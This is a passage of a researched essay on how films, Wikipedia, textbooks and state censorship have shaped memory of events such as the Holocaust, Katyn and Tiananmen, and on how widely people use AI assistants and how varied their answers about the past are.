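
The series had no visible lasting effect on opinion about prosecution. Between the first poll and the last, support rose by 3 points and opposition by 4. In between, the series seemed to win over a fifth of the country and then lose nearly all of them within a year. Some of that rise and fall may reflect who answered, because the February poll counted only viewers, who were younger, better educated and more interested in politics than other West Germans.

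The brief change in opinion may still have mattered because of its timing. In July 1979 the West German parliament voted against a time limit on prosecuting murder, a limit that would have ended new cases against Nazi killers. Several members mentioned the series in their speeches, according to Schulmuseum's *No statute of limitations on murder*. Parliament had been debating the question since 1960, so nobody can show that the series decided the vote. The series also helped establish "Holocaust" in German as the name for the murder of the Jews.

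### Wikipedia's visible history

Some Wikipedia volunteers are administrators, who can lock pages and block accounts. Each article's public history shows the time of every change and the account that made it.

Grabowski and Klein's *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023) used these records to investigate how English Wikipedia covers the Holocaust in Poland. They examined about two dozen articles and more than 300 of the pages where editors settle disputes, as Klein describes in Chapman University's *Exposing the Holocaust Lies on the Dark Side of Wikipedia* (2023). They concluded that for about a decade a group of committed editors had promoted a Polish nationalist version, in articles that minimized Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles had done to save Jews, and insinuated that most Jews supported Communism. The study shows that such distortion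 can last for years on pages that hundreds of thousands of people read every month, according to Grabowski in the University of Ottawa's *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*. It can't show how common distortion is on Wikipedia as a whole, because the articles were chosen for a suspected problem.

Wikipedia's volunteers soon responded to the paper. Their newsletter published a review, *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the Holocaust* (2023), in an issue by TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer. Nathan TeBlunthuis, who wrote the review, accepted the paper's central finding. Piotr Konieczny, who shares the issue's byline, is one of the editors the paper criticizes, and he rejects its charges. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers, also took up the matter and barred several editors from the topic in May 2023. The committee judges editors'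 conduct and doesn't rule on historical accuracy, so it left other volunteers to repair the articles.

The Croatian edition of Wikipedia had a more serious problem because the people responsible for enforcing its rules were the cause. From about 2011 to 2020, a group of nationalist administrators controlled it and blocked editors who objected. Articles played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. The slant was easier to notice because Croatian speakers can also read the Serbian and Bosnian editions without much difficulty. In 2013 Croatia's education minister advised students not to use the site. Volunteers from other editions eventually helped ban one of the group's leaders, and in 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, published an outside expert's assessment of what had happened.

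In both cases, outsiders could prove what had happened because the evidence was public. WDR's changes to *Holocaust* were much harder to study. Schulz needed the broadcaster's archive, and even there she found no explanation of why the editors had moved several scenes of Jewish resistance so that they came after scenes of torture and killing. An AI company can likewise change how its assistant describes an event without leaving a public record of the old answer, the new one or the reason.

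Correction could still be slow, even though anyone could read Wikipedia's edits. The administrators of Croatian Wikipedia kept control for most of a decade. Grabowski argues that a small group of insiders made it practically impossible to restore balance to the articles on Poland. A public edit history helps only if enough people read it, understand the subject and have the power to act, and AI may be drawing readers away from Wikipedia.

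### Persuasion or agreement

This evidence may overstate what media can do. In 1960 the sociologist Joseph Klapper reviewed the research and concluded that mass communication usually reinforces opinions people already hold and seldom converts anyone. People choose what to watch, and they discuss it with others who think as they do.

In the Civil War study, Esposito and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether Griffith's film persuaded its audiences or revived beliefs they already had. Many white Northerners may have been receptive to the claim that neither side had really been wrong. The difference matters less for collective memory than it seems, since a revived belief can also change a country if people begin to act on it. But the uncertainty limits the lesson for AI, because a slanted source may have much less effect on a public that isn't already inclined to agree with it.

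The West German surveys also found opinions that the series had not changed. JTA reported that 59 percent thought Germans could no longer be held responsible for Nazi crimes, and 51 percent believed that Germans at the time had not known about the crimes against the Jews. Tilman Ernst of the education agency described opposition that logical arguments could not overcome. The American students, by contrast, had no reason to care whether Japan's military advisers were French or American, and they picked up the error easily.

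Jan Assmann's distinction between knowledge and memory may explain the difference. A film or program can probably change what people know about another group's past more easily than the story they tell about their own. *The Birth of a Nation* did affect a group's story about itself, but it flattered its white audience, while Germans had to accept guilt if they accepted the account in *Holocaust*. Two cases are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, AI assistants will have the most influence on subjects in which users have no stake, where users are also least likely to notice a mistake.

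The fading of these effects is a weaker reason for comfort, because people's exposure was brief. *Holocaust* ran for four evenings, and most people who saw Griffith's film probably saw it once. Someone who consults an assistant every week is more like a regular Wikipedia reader, who may meet the same slant for years. Grabowski and Klein documented distortions in Wikipedia articles but did not measure what readers of those articles came to believe.

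## How states have rewritten the past, and how well it worked

Unlike a film director or a group of Wikipedia editors, a government can put one account of the past in every classroom for decades, lock away the documents that contradict it, and punish people who disagree in public. Many governments have done all three. Whether they changed what people believed is harder to establish, but researchers have measured some of the effects in China, Germany and Ukraine.

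### Tools for rewriting the past

In June 1953 the Soviet leadership arrested Lavrentiy Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, and in December it had him shot. The *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* had recently published an admiring article about him. Its editors sent subscribers replacement pages and advised them to cut out the old ones with scissors or a razor blade. The new pages had longer entries on the Bering Sea and on Friedrich Wilhelm von Bergholz, an eighteenth-century courtier. Western libraries also received the pages and could keep both versions, so the attempt to remove Beria became one of the best-known facts about the encyclopedia. The removal depended on subscribers replacing the pages themselves, but a government that controls an AI assistant's answers would not need readers' cooperation to change them.

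Soviet retouchers did the same with photographs. A picture from 1937 shows Stalin beside the Moscow–Volga canal with Nikolai Yezhov, Beria's predecessor. After Yezhov's execution in 1940, a retoucher painted water over him. The collector David King published many such pairs in *The Commissar Vanishes* (1997). He also found that the designer Alexander Rodchenko had inked over the faces of purged officials in his own copy of a book he had designed. Owning a picture of a disgraced person was dangerous, so people censored their own books.

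Closed archives protect a false account from historians. When Germany and the Soviet Union signed their non-aggression pact in August 1939, they added a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. The United States published the German copy in 1948. Soviet officials denied that the protocol existed and kept their own copy in a closed Communist Party archive. They acknowledged the protocol only in December 1989, and the Soviet copy came to light in 1992.

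Governments also outlaw unapproved history. In 2014 Russia made it a crime to knowingly spread false information about what the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. Two years later, a court in Perm fined Vladimir Luzgin 200,000 rubles for reposting an article that said the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Both countries did invade Poland that September, as they had arranged in a secret protocol the month before.

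Compulsory textbooks reach far more people than a doctored photograph or a court case. In the 2000s the Chinese government rewrote the high school politics textbooks that every province except Shanghai uses. The chair of the committee in charge wrote that the new books "will influence an entire generation of young people".

### A new textbook in China

Economists could test that prediction because the government introduced the books in different provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010, and only for pupils just starting high school. Two pupils a year apart at the same school could therefore study from different books. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates in 2013. The students came from 29 provinces and had started high school between 2006 and 2009. About 94 percent picked out the textbook cover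 that the researchers expected from their province and the year they started high school.

The researchers estimated the effect of the new books with this equation:

y = γ + δ + βN + ε

Here y is a student's answer to a survey question, γ is what the student's year group has in common across China, and δ is what students from the same province have in common. N is 1 for students who had the new textbook and 0 for others, β is the effect of the new textbook, and ε is the remaining individual variation. For example, if trust in officials rose by 0.3 points between two year groups in a province that switched, but by only 0.1 in provinces that didn't, β would be 0.2.

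Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common, rated China as more democratic and were more skeptical of free markets. The government had wanted all of these changes. Most were modest, at 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of people who adopted a view because of the message, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across all the questions was 8 percent, so out of 50 students who would not otherwise have held the desired view, about four would have adopted it because of the textbook. The rate was above 20 percent for more than a quarter of the questions. Earlier research had put the rate for the American television channel Fox News at 3 to 8 percent.

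Students' answers ranged across the whole scale, and the results were similar for science students, whose politics exam mattered much less for university admission. This suggests that students were not simply repeating what they had learned for the exam. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, though it might have if the new books had just made them more agreeable.

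The government did not achieve some of its aims. The books did not significantly change how students saw ethnic minorities or their own national identity. Views on protecting the environment moved slightly away from the government's aim, possibly because students saw a conflict with economic growth.

The survey also took place one to four years after the students had left school, so the effects had lasted at least that long. The results show that a compulsory textbook can change young people's opinion of their government, even when they know who wrote it. A history textbook might do the same for their opinion of the past, but these were politics textbooks, and the survey did not cover historical events.

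### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

The Nazi government taught racial hatred throughout the school curriculum, not only in biology. Young people also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. The regime ended in 1945, and Germans have since heard a very different account of it. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for traces of Nazi teaching half a century later.

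The researchers used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that covered 264 towns and cities and included seven questions about Jews. One was whether Jews were partly responsible for their own persecution, which concerns history as well as prejudice. About 17 percent of respondents leaned toward agreeing. The researchers counted people as committed antisemites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to this question and two others.

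About 4 percent of all respondents met that definition, compared with about 10 percent of those born in the 1930s. People born in the 1920s also had more negative views of Jews on average, but the men among them were not unusually likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest this is because many of the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war.

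Local history made a large difference. Parties with an exclusively antisemitic program had stood in German elections since the 1890s, long before the Nazis existed. Voigtländer and Voth took each district's average vote for such parties between 1890 and 1912 as a measure of older prejudice. Their estimates imply that growing up under the Nazis raised the share of committed antisemites by roughly

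4.3 + 0.4s percentage points

where s is the old vote share in percent. In a place where these parties had received no votes, the increase was 4.3 points. Where they had received 10 percent, it was 8.3 points.

Voth told AP that indoctrination "has to be compatible to something people already believe", as the St. Louis Jewish Light's *Study* reports. The results support a weaker claim, because the increase was considerable even where the old antisemitic parties had no votes. People in those places may still have been prejudiced, since in many of them no antisemitic party had stood, which the researchers counted as zero votes. The general pattern held when they left such places out.

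They also checked whether the increase was larger in towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members per person. It wasn't, so they conclude by elimination that schools and youth organizations probably mattered most. Every town had Nazi schools, so nobody could compare towns with and without them. The study also can't separate the effect of school lessons from the effect of what children heard at home, where parents may have been antisemitic.

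Even so, opinions that children had formed by the age of 15 were still visible when they were around 60 or 70, after decades of public condemnation. But nine out of ten people in the most affected group were not committed antisemites.

### Students who did not look

Censorship removes accounts that compete with the one in textbooks. In the spring of 1989, students led mass protests in Beijing for political reform. *The Agency of Amnesia* (2026) reports that 50,000 to 200,000 marched to Tiananmen Square from the city's leading universities. The army crushed the protests on 3 and 4 June. On 5 June, photographers took pictures of an unknown man standing in front of a column of tanks, and he became famous around the world as "Tank Man".

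About 25 years later, the NPR reporter Louisa Lim showed the photograph to 100 students at four Beijing universities. Only 15 identified it as Beijing in 1989, and 19 thought it showed a military parade, according to KLCC (2014), a public radio station in Oregon. One doctoral student asked if it was taken in South Korea, and an astronomy student guessed Kosovo.

The test was informal, and the interviews, which World Politics Review's *Amid Crackdown, China's Dissidents Fight to Keep the Spirit of Tiananmen Alive* describes as random, fell well short of a proper sample of Chinese students. Some of the 85 may have recognized the picture but thought it unwise to say so to a foreign reporter. Others may have known about the killings without having seen this photograph. The test can't show how many young Chinese people know what happened in 1989. It does suggest that one of the best-known images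 of the twentieth century had largely disappeared from the city where it was taken, while most people who remembered the events were still alive.

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether people would learn censored information once the government's block was removed. From late 2015, they followed about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities for 18 months. They gave a randomly chosen group free use of a premium tool for getting around the government's internet filter. They also sent some of these students newsletters about foreign news sites for four months. In the last two months, the newsletters included four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

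Giving students the free tool alone barely increased their knowledge of censored news. Only 55 percent of those who received it without encouragement activated it. The researchers also gave away premium accounts for a Chinese video service at the same time, and 86 percent of the winners activated them within a week. Students who used the tool mostly visited sites such as Google and YouTube. Fewer than 5 percent of the active users regularly read foreign news.

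The encouraged students behaved differently, even after the payments stopped. They spent 3.4 more minutes a week on the newspaper's site than students who had received only the tool. For comparison, Chen and Yang point out that the newspaper's American subscribers averaged only about 13 minutes. When the free access ran out, 23 percent of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

They were also 42 percent more likely than other students to have heard of protests in Greater China during the previous decade, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. They probably learned about some of these protests on Wikipedia, which they had begun to read more. Hardly anyone claimed to have heard of a "Tomorrow Revolution" that the researchers had invented, so the students weren't just saying yes to everything. Their trust in China's central government fell by about a fifth.

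Many of the other students didn't expect foreign news to tell them much that domestic news didn't. Fewer than 1 percent were unaware of censorship, so ignorance of it doesn't explain why they had stayed away. Fear probably doesn't either, because a few dollars changed their behavior. In an American Economic Association article, Yang concludes, "We need to tell people where to look."

Once students did look, the effect was large, with a median persuasion rate of about 45 percent, compared with 8 percent for the textbooks at a similar university. But the news did not spread far by word of mouth. Students whose roommate read foreign news and knew about a censored event were only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang estimate that this is too little to inform the whole student population unless many more students start reading foreign news. Their participants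 were elite students, and a quarter dropped out before the end, though at similar rates in every group.

### Katyn

In the spring of 1940, the Soviet secret police shot nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners, including thousands of army officers, on the orders of Stalin and his Politburo. They buried more than 4,000 of them in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. The Germans captured the area in July 1941 and announced in 1943 that they had found the graves. The Soviet government said the Germans had killed the prisoners, and after the war Poland's communist government enforced that version in schools and newspapers.

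The lie depended on when the men had died, because only the Soviet Union could have killed them in 1940. A Polish censor who fled to Sweden in 1977 took secret instructions with him. Under these rules, writers could state that someone had died at Katyn, but any date they gave had to be later than July 1941.

Many families could see that the official date made no sense, because letters from their husbands and fathers in Soviet camps had stopped in the spring of 1940. Polish exiles published further evidence abroad, and foreign radio stations broadcast it into Poland. In 1981, during a brief period of greater freedom, activists put up a memorial with the date 1940 in a Warsaw cemetery. The authorities removed it at once and later installed one that blamed the Nazis.

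The Soviet government admitted responsibility for the Katyn massacre in April 1990. Nobody could run a free survey in communist Poland, so there is no reliable figure for how many people believed the official story, but it clearly failed to displace the true one. The victims' families had private evidence, and many other Poles already had good reasons to distrust Moscow.

### The famine in Ukraine

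Ukrainians had less chance to keep a public record of what happened to them. Between 1932 and 1934 over three million people starved to death in Soviet Ukraine. Officials had demanded more grain than farms could deliver after a bad harvest. When villages fell short, officials confiscated their remaining food and stopped people from leaving to look for more. The government denied the famine for half a century. When the 1937 census found far fewer people than Stalin had announced, he suppressed the results and had the organizers arrested.

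Rozenas and Zhukov (2019), in *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, compared 386 Ukrainian districts to find out whether those that had suffered more behaved differently later. The districts may also have differed in other ways, so the researchers used unusual weather in 1931 and 1932 to predict where more people would die. The method is the same as using an earlier film's route to predict where *The Birth of a Nation* would be shown. This table gives their estimates of what happened to local opposition to Moscow when famine mortality doubled, in standard deviations:

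| Period | Measure of opposition | Threat of punishment by Moscow | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–44 | Fewer camps of pro-Soviet partisans | Mostly weak | +0.77 |
| 1946–58 | Votes against the only candidate | Strong | −0.45 |
| 1987–91 | Anti-Soviet protests | Mostly weak | +0.45 |
| 2002–14 | Votes against pro-Russian parties and candidates | Weak | +0.36 |
| 2009–13 | Protests against a pro-Russian president | Weak | +0.50 |

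In the 1950s, the districts with the most famine deaths appeared to be the most loyal, because people there had learned what the state could do and voted accordingly. Three decades later, when the state was weaker, the same districts protested more than others. A 2017 survey in eastern Ukraine found a similar pattern among individuals. People who had lost relatives in the famine were more opposed to pro-Russian armed groups, except in places those groups had recently controlled.

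So people's silence about an event doesn't necessarily mean they have forgotten it. The same caution applies to Lim's students in Beijing, although they had less obvious reason to hide their views than voters under Stalin did.

Rozenas and Zhukov measured political behavior, not memory. A district could inherit a dislike of Moscow without anyone in it telling stories about the famine. After independence in 1991, Ukrainian schools and politicians began to commemorate the famine openly. That could explain why most Ukrainians now know about it, but a national curriculum would not by itself make the worst-hit districts behave differently from other districts.

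Bad weather had contributed to the poor harvest, so the Soviet government could offer a partly true excuse. Yet in the 2017 survey, people in districts where the weather had been worst were less likely than others to blame natural causes for the famine, and more likely to call it a deliberate attempt to destroy the Ukrainian people. In those districts, more people had died and officials had punished missed quotas more severely.

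### The canceled exams of 1988

By the late 1980s, under Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, Soviet newspapers and novels were describing Stalin's crimes in detail, but schools still taught from the old textbooks. Pupils could read in the newspaper that their lessons were false. In June 1988 the government canceled the final history exams for more than 50 million schoolchildren. The government newspaper *Izvestia* wrote that the guilt of the people who had deceived one generation after another was immense.

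Few governments have admitted so publicly that their official history had failed. The state itself had begun to allow other accounts, and comparison with them discredited the textbooks. Without that decision, teachers might have gone on using the textbooks for years, so the episode doesn't show that pupils had disbelieved them.

The change was not permanent either. In December 2021 Russia's Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, which activists had founded in the late 1980s to document the victims of Soviet repression.

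### When it works

Control of schools seems to help a lot, but it isn't enough. The Nazis, the Chinese Communist Party and the governments of the Soviet Union and communist Poland all controlled what children learned, but their results differed widely. Schools reach people early, teach them for years and test them at the end. A country's main AI assistant might reach pupils for just as long, but the pupils would choose what to ask it.

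People can reject an official account if they have another source they trust. Polish families had letters, but most German children in the 1930s had only their parents to contradict what they were taught. The former Hitler Youth leader Alfons Heck later wrote that his generation never had a chance unless their parents were brave enough to resist and pass their opposition on. Access to another source may make little difference by itself. Cantoni and colleagues found that the new textbooks affected Chinese students about equally whether or not they followed foreign media.

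Censorship is much easier when few people look for other accounts, because the government doesn't have to block every source. This is the condition that AI assistants could change most. A student who asks an uncensored assistant about Beijing in 1989 doesn't have to know which newspaper to read. But a student who has never heard of the protests has no reason to ask.

The evidence on existing beliefs is more mixed than Voth's remark suggests. Nazi teaching worked best where antisemitism was already common, and the official story of Katyn contradicted what many Poles knew. In Chen and Yang's experiment, however, uncensored news had more effect on students who started with a favorable view of the government. This may be partly because the critical students had less room to become more critical. Still, the experiment shows that information can change people's minds even when it contradicts their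 beliefs.

Censorship should get easier over time, because witnesses die. The Soviet Union admitted to Katyn after 50 years, and Ukraine's communist leadership acknowledged the famine after 55. Both periods are well within the eighty years that Jan Assmann gives for communicative memory, so many people who remembered the events were still alive. The protests of 1989 will reach that limit in about 2069. Lim's test suggests that a government may not need to wait for the witnesses to die. Most of the students she met had parents old enough to remember 1989, but parents don't pass on a memory if they decide it's safer not to talk about it.

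These cases may also make state efforts to rewrite the past look less effective than they are. Historians can study Katyn and the famine because the government that hid them lost power and some of its archives opened. A completely successful revision would leave no evidence to study. For example, if every original print of the canal photograph had disappeared, nobody could tell that Yezhov had been removed from it.

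## How many people rely on AI answers, and how alike the answers are

The first of the five claims is that many people ask a few AI systems about the past. In four years, AI assistants have reached far more people than the Chinese government's new textbooks, mostly because people chose to use them, whereas the government could order schools to use its textbooks. There is good evidence that many people ask a few systems for information in general, but much less evidence about how often they ask about the past.

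### How many people ask

The largest figure comes from OpenAI. Adam Fry, who leads its consumer products, said in November 2026 that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months, according to Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. OpenAI counts weekly users, and the number of people is probably smaller. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in a 2025 study by the company's researchers. They identified visitors without an account by browser cookies, so someone who used ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop could be counted twice. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the duplicates.

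Surveys avoid this problem because they count people. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*. They found that 49 percent used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily. Among people under 30, 66 percent used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those aged 65 and over. The people who remember the most of the last century are therefore the least likely to see chatbots' answers about it and notice mistakes.

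AI summaries above search results reach even more people. In the same survey, 60 percent of adults said they read them, as did 72 percent of those under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*. Another 10 percent of adults weren't sure. Unlike chatbot users, people using a search engine may read an AI answer without having asked for one.

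Fry also said that ChatGPT now receives about one search-like query for every five that Google receives. If people used only these two services, about one search in six would go to ChatGPT. Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, explains that OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that OpenAI has not said how it compared its figures with Google's.

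This ratio may understate reliance on AI for history. A model can answer who invented the radio without searching the web, and OpenAI's count would then exclude that question. Google's total also includes searches by people who type the name of a website they want to visit, and many other Google searches now produce an AI summary.

Most people who use AI assistants still use search engines, though they may search less. The analytics company Similarweb found that 95 percent of ChatGPT users still use Google (reported in Southern, 2026, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*). A research paper linked wider access to ChatGPT's search feature with a 9 percent fall in traditional searches (reported in Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search*).

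### News, schoolwork and history

The subjects people ask about matter more here than how often they ask. About four in ten adults in Pew's survey use AI to search for information, the most common use. This is also the main use in the six countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), where 24 percent of people did it weekly.

News is a much smaller use. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent of people across the countries in the institute's 2026 Digital News Report used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. The share was 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest. Only 1 percent of people called AI their main source of news. People who use chatbots for news also tend to follow the news closely already, so they have other accounts to compare the chatbot's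 answers with.

About half of American teenagers have used chatbots for schoolwork, according to a Pew survey published in February 2026. OpenAI's 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, used an automatic classifier to sort a large sample of conversations by subject. Tutoring and teaching made up about 10 percent of messages, and requests for information rose from 14 to 24 percent in a year.

No figure exists for how many people ask AI about history. Pew did not list history among the uses it asked about, and OpenAI's researchers did not make it a separate category. They would have counted a question about the Berlin Wall as a request for information, or as tutoring if a pupil wanted an explanation. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so even if only 1 percent concerned the past, that would be 25 million a day.

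It is also unclear which sources AI assistants are replacing. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, a survey of about 1,800 Americans for the American Historical Association found that their three most common sources of information about the past were documentaries, fictional films and television, and television news. Someone who watches a war film and then asks a chatbot what really happened is using the chatbot in addition to the film, and may end up better informed than someone who only watched it. In other cases the chatbot does replace a source, as when a pupil asks it a question instead of reading the textbook chapter.

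### A few companies

ChatGPT is still the most used chatbot, but its lead is less clear than it was. Pew Research Center's survey report *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* found that 44 percent of American adults used ChatGPT, 24 percent Google's Gemini, 17 percent Microsoft's Copilot, 14 percent Meta AI, 8 percent xAI's Grok, 6 percent Anthropic's Claude and 3 percent Character.ai. These shares add up to 116 percent, but only 49 percent of adults use chatbots, so the average user has tried or uses more than two.

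The market can change quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share among phone apps fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent. Together they still had about 70 percent, down from 84. App data leave out the summaries in Google's search results, which may give Google a wider audience than ChatGPT has. The first claim is therefore right that a few companies supply most of the answers, but no company supplies nearly all of them, whereas a state publisher can supply nearly all textbooks.

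A government can change which AI assistant is widely used in its own country. In December 2025 El Salvador and xAI announced a plan to bring Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. Few Americans use Grok, but this plan could make it the assistant that a generation of Salvadorans grows up with. Estonia's AI Leap program began in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades. OpenAI was its first partner and supplied a version of ChatGPT made for education.

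By contrast, the two largest school districts in the United States have announced restrictions on generative AI. In September 2026 New York City announced a ban for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, Education Week reported. Pupils with phones can still ask a chatbot at home, but the rules prevent one company's product from becoming the official reference book.

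Estonia gave its program to the eleventh grade but not at first to the twelfth, so researchers could compare the two grades to estimate the program's effect. Cantoni and colleagues measured the effect of China's textbooks in a similar way, by comparing pupils a year apart. The comparison would be weaker in Estonia because many twelfth-graders were already using ChatGPT on their own.

### Opening the source

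Most assistants now show links when they have searched the web, so readers can check an answer they doubt. In March 2025 Pew recorded the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of Google searches that produced an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of those that didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1 percent of the time.

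The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google shows them more often for some kinds of searches, such as full questions, and a person who wants a single date may have no reason to open a page, with or without a summary. But the 1 percent figure doesn't depend on that comparison, and it means that almost no one given a summary opened the pages it cited.

People who use chatbots for news describe themselves as more careful. The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 countries how often they click through to the original source. Only 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often do so from a chatbot, compared with 19 percent from a search engine. But only 9 percent of respondents used chatbots for news at all, so the 4 percent amounts to roughly 45 percent of those users.

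They were describing their own behavior, and people tend to overstate good habits. They were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say that they clicked to verify something or learn more about the source. So some people do check, at least among those with a strong interest in the news. Nobody has published a similar figure for questions about history, where readers may feel less need to check because the events are over.

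### Counting what a model claims

Having several AI companies in the market protects against a single account of the past only if their products give different answers. Researchers have used different methods to measure how similar the answers are, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

The most detailed measurement comes from Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. They tested 27 models, released between late 2022 and August 2025, on 155 topics. Many are historical, such as the Berlin Wall, the Partition of India, the Soweto uprising, the Dreyfus affair and the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. They gave every model 200 differently worded requests about each topic, such as "write me an essay about" it. They ran the models with and without retrieval and collected 1.7 million answers.

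They then used another model to break the answers into about 70 million single claims. A program put two claims in the same group only if each implied the other. "The Wall went up in 1961" and "construction of the Wall began in 1961" would belong together, but "the Wall fell in 1989" would start a new group.

Simply counting the groups would give a claim that appears once as much weight as one that appears in every essay. The researchers therefore borrowed a formula that ecologists use to measure the diversity of species:

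D = e^(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of all claims in one group, and Σ is the sum over all groups. If a model makes four different claims about the invention of radio equally often, D is 4. If one claim makes up 70 percent of the total and the other three 10 percent each, D is only about 2.6, because a reader will mostly see that first claim. They also adjusted the samples before comparing models, because a model that makes many different rare claims must give more answers before they appear.

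By this measure, models have become more diverse over time in every family tested except Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o, released a year earlier. This is evidence against Yasseri's prediction that each generation of models will give a narrower range of answers than the last.

Retrieval raised the average score by 70 percent, from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more of their training data and so repeat the same passages.

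Ordinary web search still offered the widest range. The top 40 Google results for a topic scored 3,110 on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the highest-scoring model. The true gap was probably wider, because the sample of web pages was too small to include everything a search would find. But GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and if the trend continued, newer models may have caught up.

Few people read 40 web pages about the Berlin Wall or ask a chatbot about it in 200 different ways, so the comparison is about what a whole population of readers could find. A reader who opens only the first search result might see fewer claims than one who reads a long AI answer.

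Factual errors can also raise a model's score. If a model wrote that Marconi was French, the error would count as one more distinct claim. Small models make more mistakes than large ones, which could explain part of their higher scores. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity needs to be considered together with accuracy. The scores are also somewhat too high because the program failed to group some similar claims. In a check, about 14 percent of the claims it had left ungrouped should have joined an existing group.

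### Whose version of a country's past

For topics tied to a particular country, Wright and colleagues also examined where the models' claims could have come from. They broke each topic's English and local-language Wikipedia articles into claims and looked for matches in the models' answers. The claims that matched the English article were more diverse in five of the eight countries they compared, and the claims that matched the local article were not significantly more diverse in any. An American who asks about the Gwangju uprising of 1980, in which South Korean troops killed protesters, is therefore more likely to read what English speakers have written about it than what Koreans have.

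The test may exaggerate this gap. The models answered in English, and a program can match an English sentence to another English sentence more easily than to a Korean one. Some English articles may also be longer and so contain more claims to match. Because all the requests were in English, the results don't show how the models would answer requests in Korean. Guey and colleagues found with Popov that the language of the question can change the answer considerably.

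Retrieval broadened the models' answers most for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China, and for general topics. The effect was larger for countries where the web search had found a wider range of claims (correlation 0.73). The researchers searched from the United States, which may have pushed some countries' own pages far down the results or left them out. A search from Ethiopia, for example, might have found better pages on the Ethiopian civil war.

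### Different models, similar answers

Jiang and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025): a single model's answers to an open-ended question resembled one another, and so did the answers of models from competing companies. They collected questions that people had asked chatbots and put each one to many models, 50 times per model. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the 1,250 answers fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

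Jiang and colleagues measured likeness by converting each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how close the lists were. This works well for metaphors but poorly for facts. Wright and colleagues point out that the sentence "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" has a similarity of 0.94 out of 1 to the same sentence with "not" added. When they applied this measure to their own answers, most of the increase in diversity over time disappeared, and so did the benefit of retrieval.

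In *Narrowing the Horizon* (September 2026), Peter, Simperl and Devlin examined which subjects AI models bring up. They asked for the best solution to the climate crisis in 64 wordings, 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. For eight families of models, they could compare the finished assistant with the same model before post-training.

The finished assistants covered a narrower range, bringing up renewable energy much more often and social and political change or alternative economic systems much less. Peter and colleagues describe renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear in large finished models than in small untrained ones, but their figure is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of how often the topic appears. If the untrained model mentions renewable energy in 30 percent of its answers, its odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying those odds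 by 45 gives about 19 to 1, or 95 percent of answers. The topic would appear about three times as often, and almost every user would see it.

They found a similar narrowing when they asked about poverty and homelessness. The finished models were more likely to suggest universal basic income and less likely to suggest reforms affecting landlords. Asking a model to brainstorm before it answered restored some of the lost variety. They did not test historical questions or include retrieval. They also used the cheaper versions of the leading companies' models, which did not all follow the pattern of the older models. For example, these cheaper versions mentioned nuclear power much more often.

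### How the findings fit together

Wright and colleagues compared new models with old ones, while Peter and colleagues compared finished models with the same models at an earlier stage of training. A model released in 2025 can therefore give more varied answers than one from 2023 even if post-training made both models' answers less varied.

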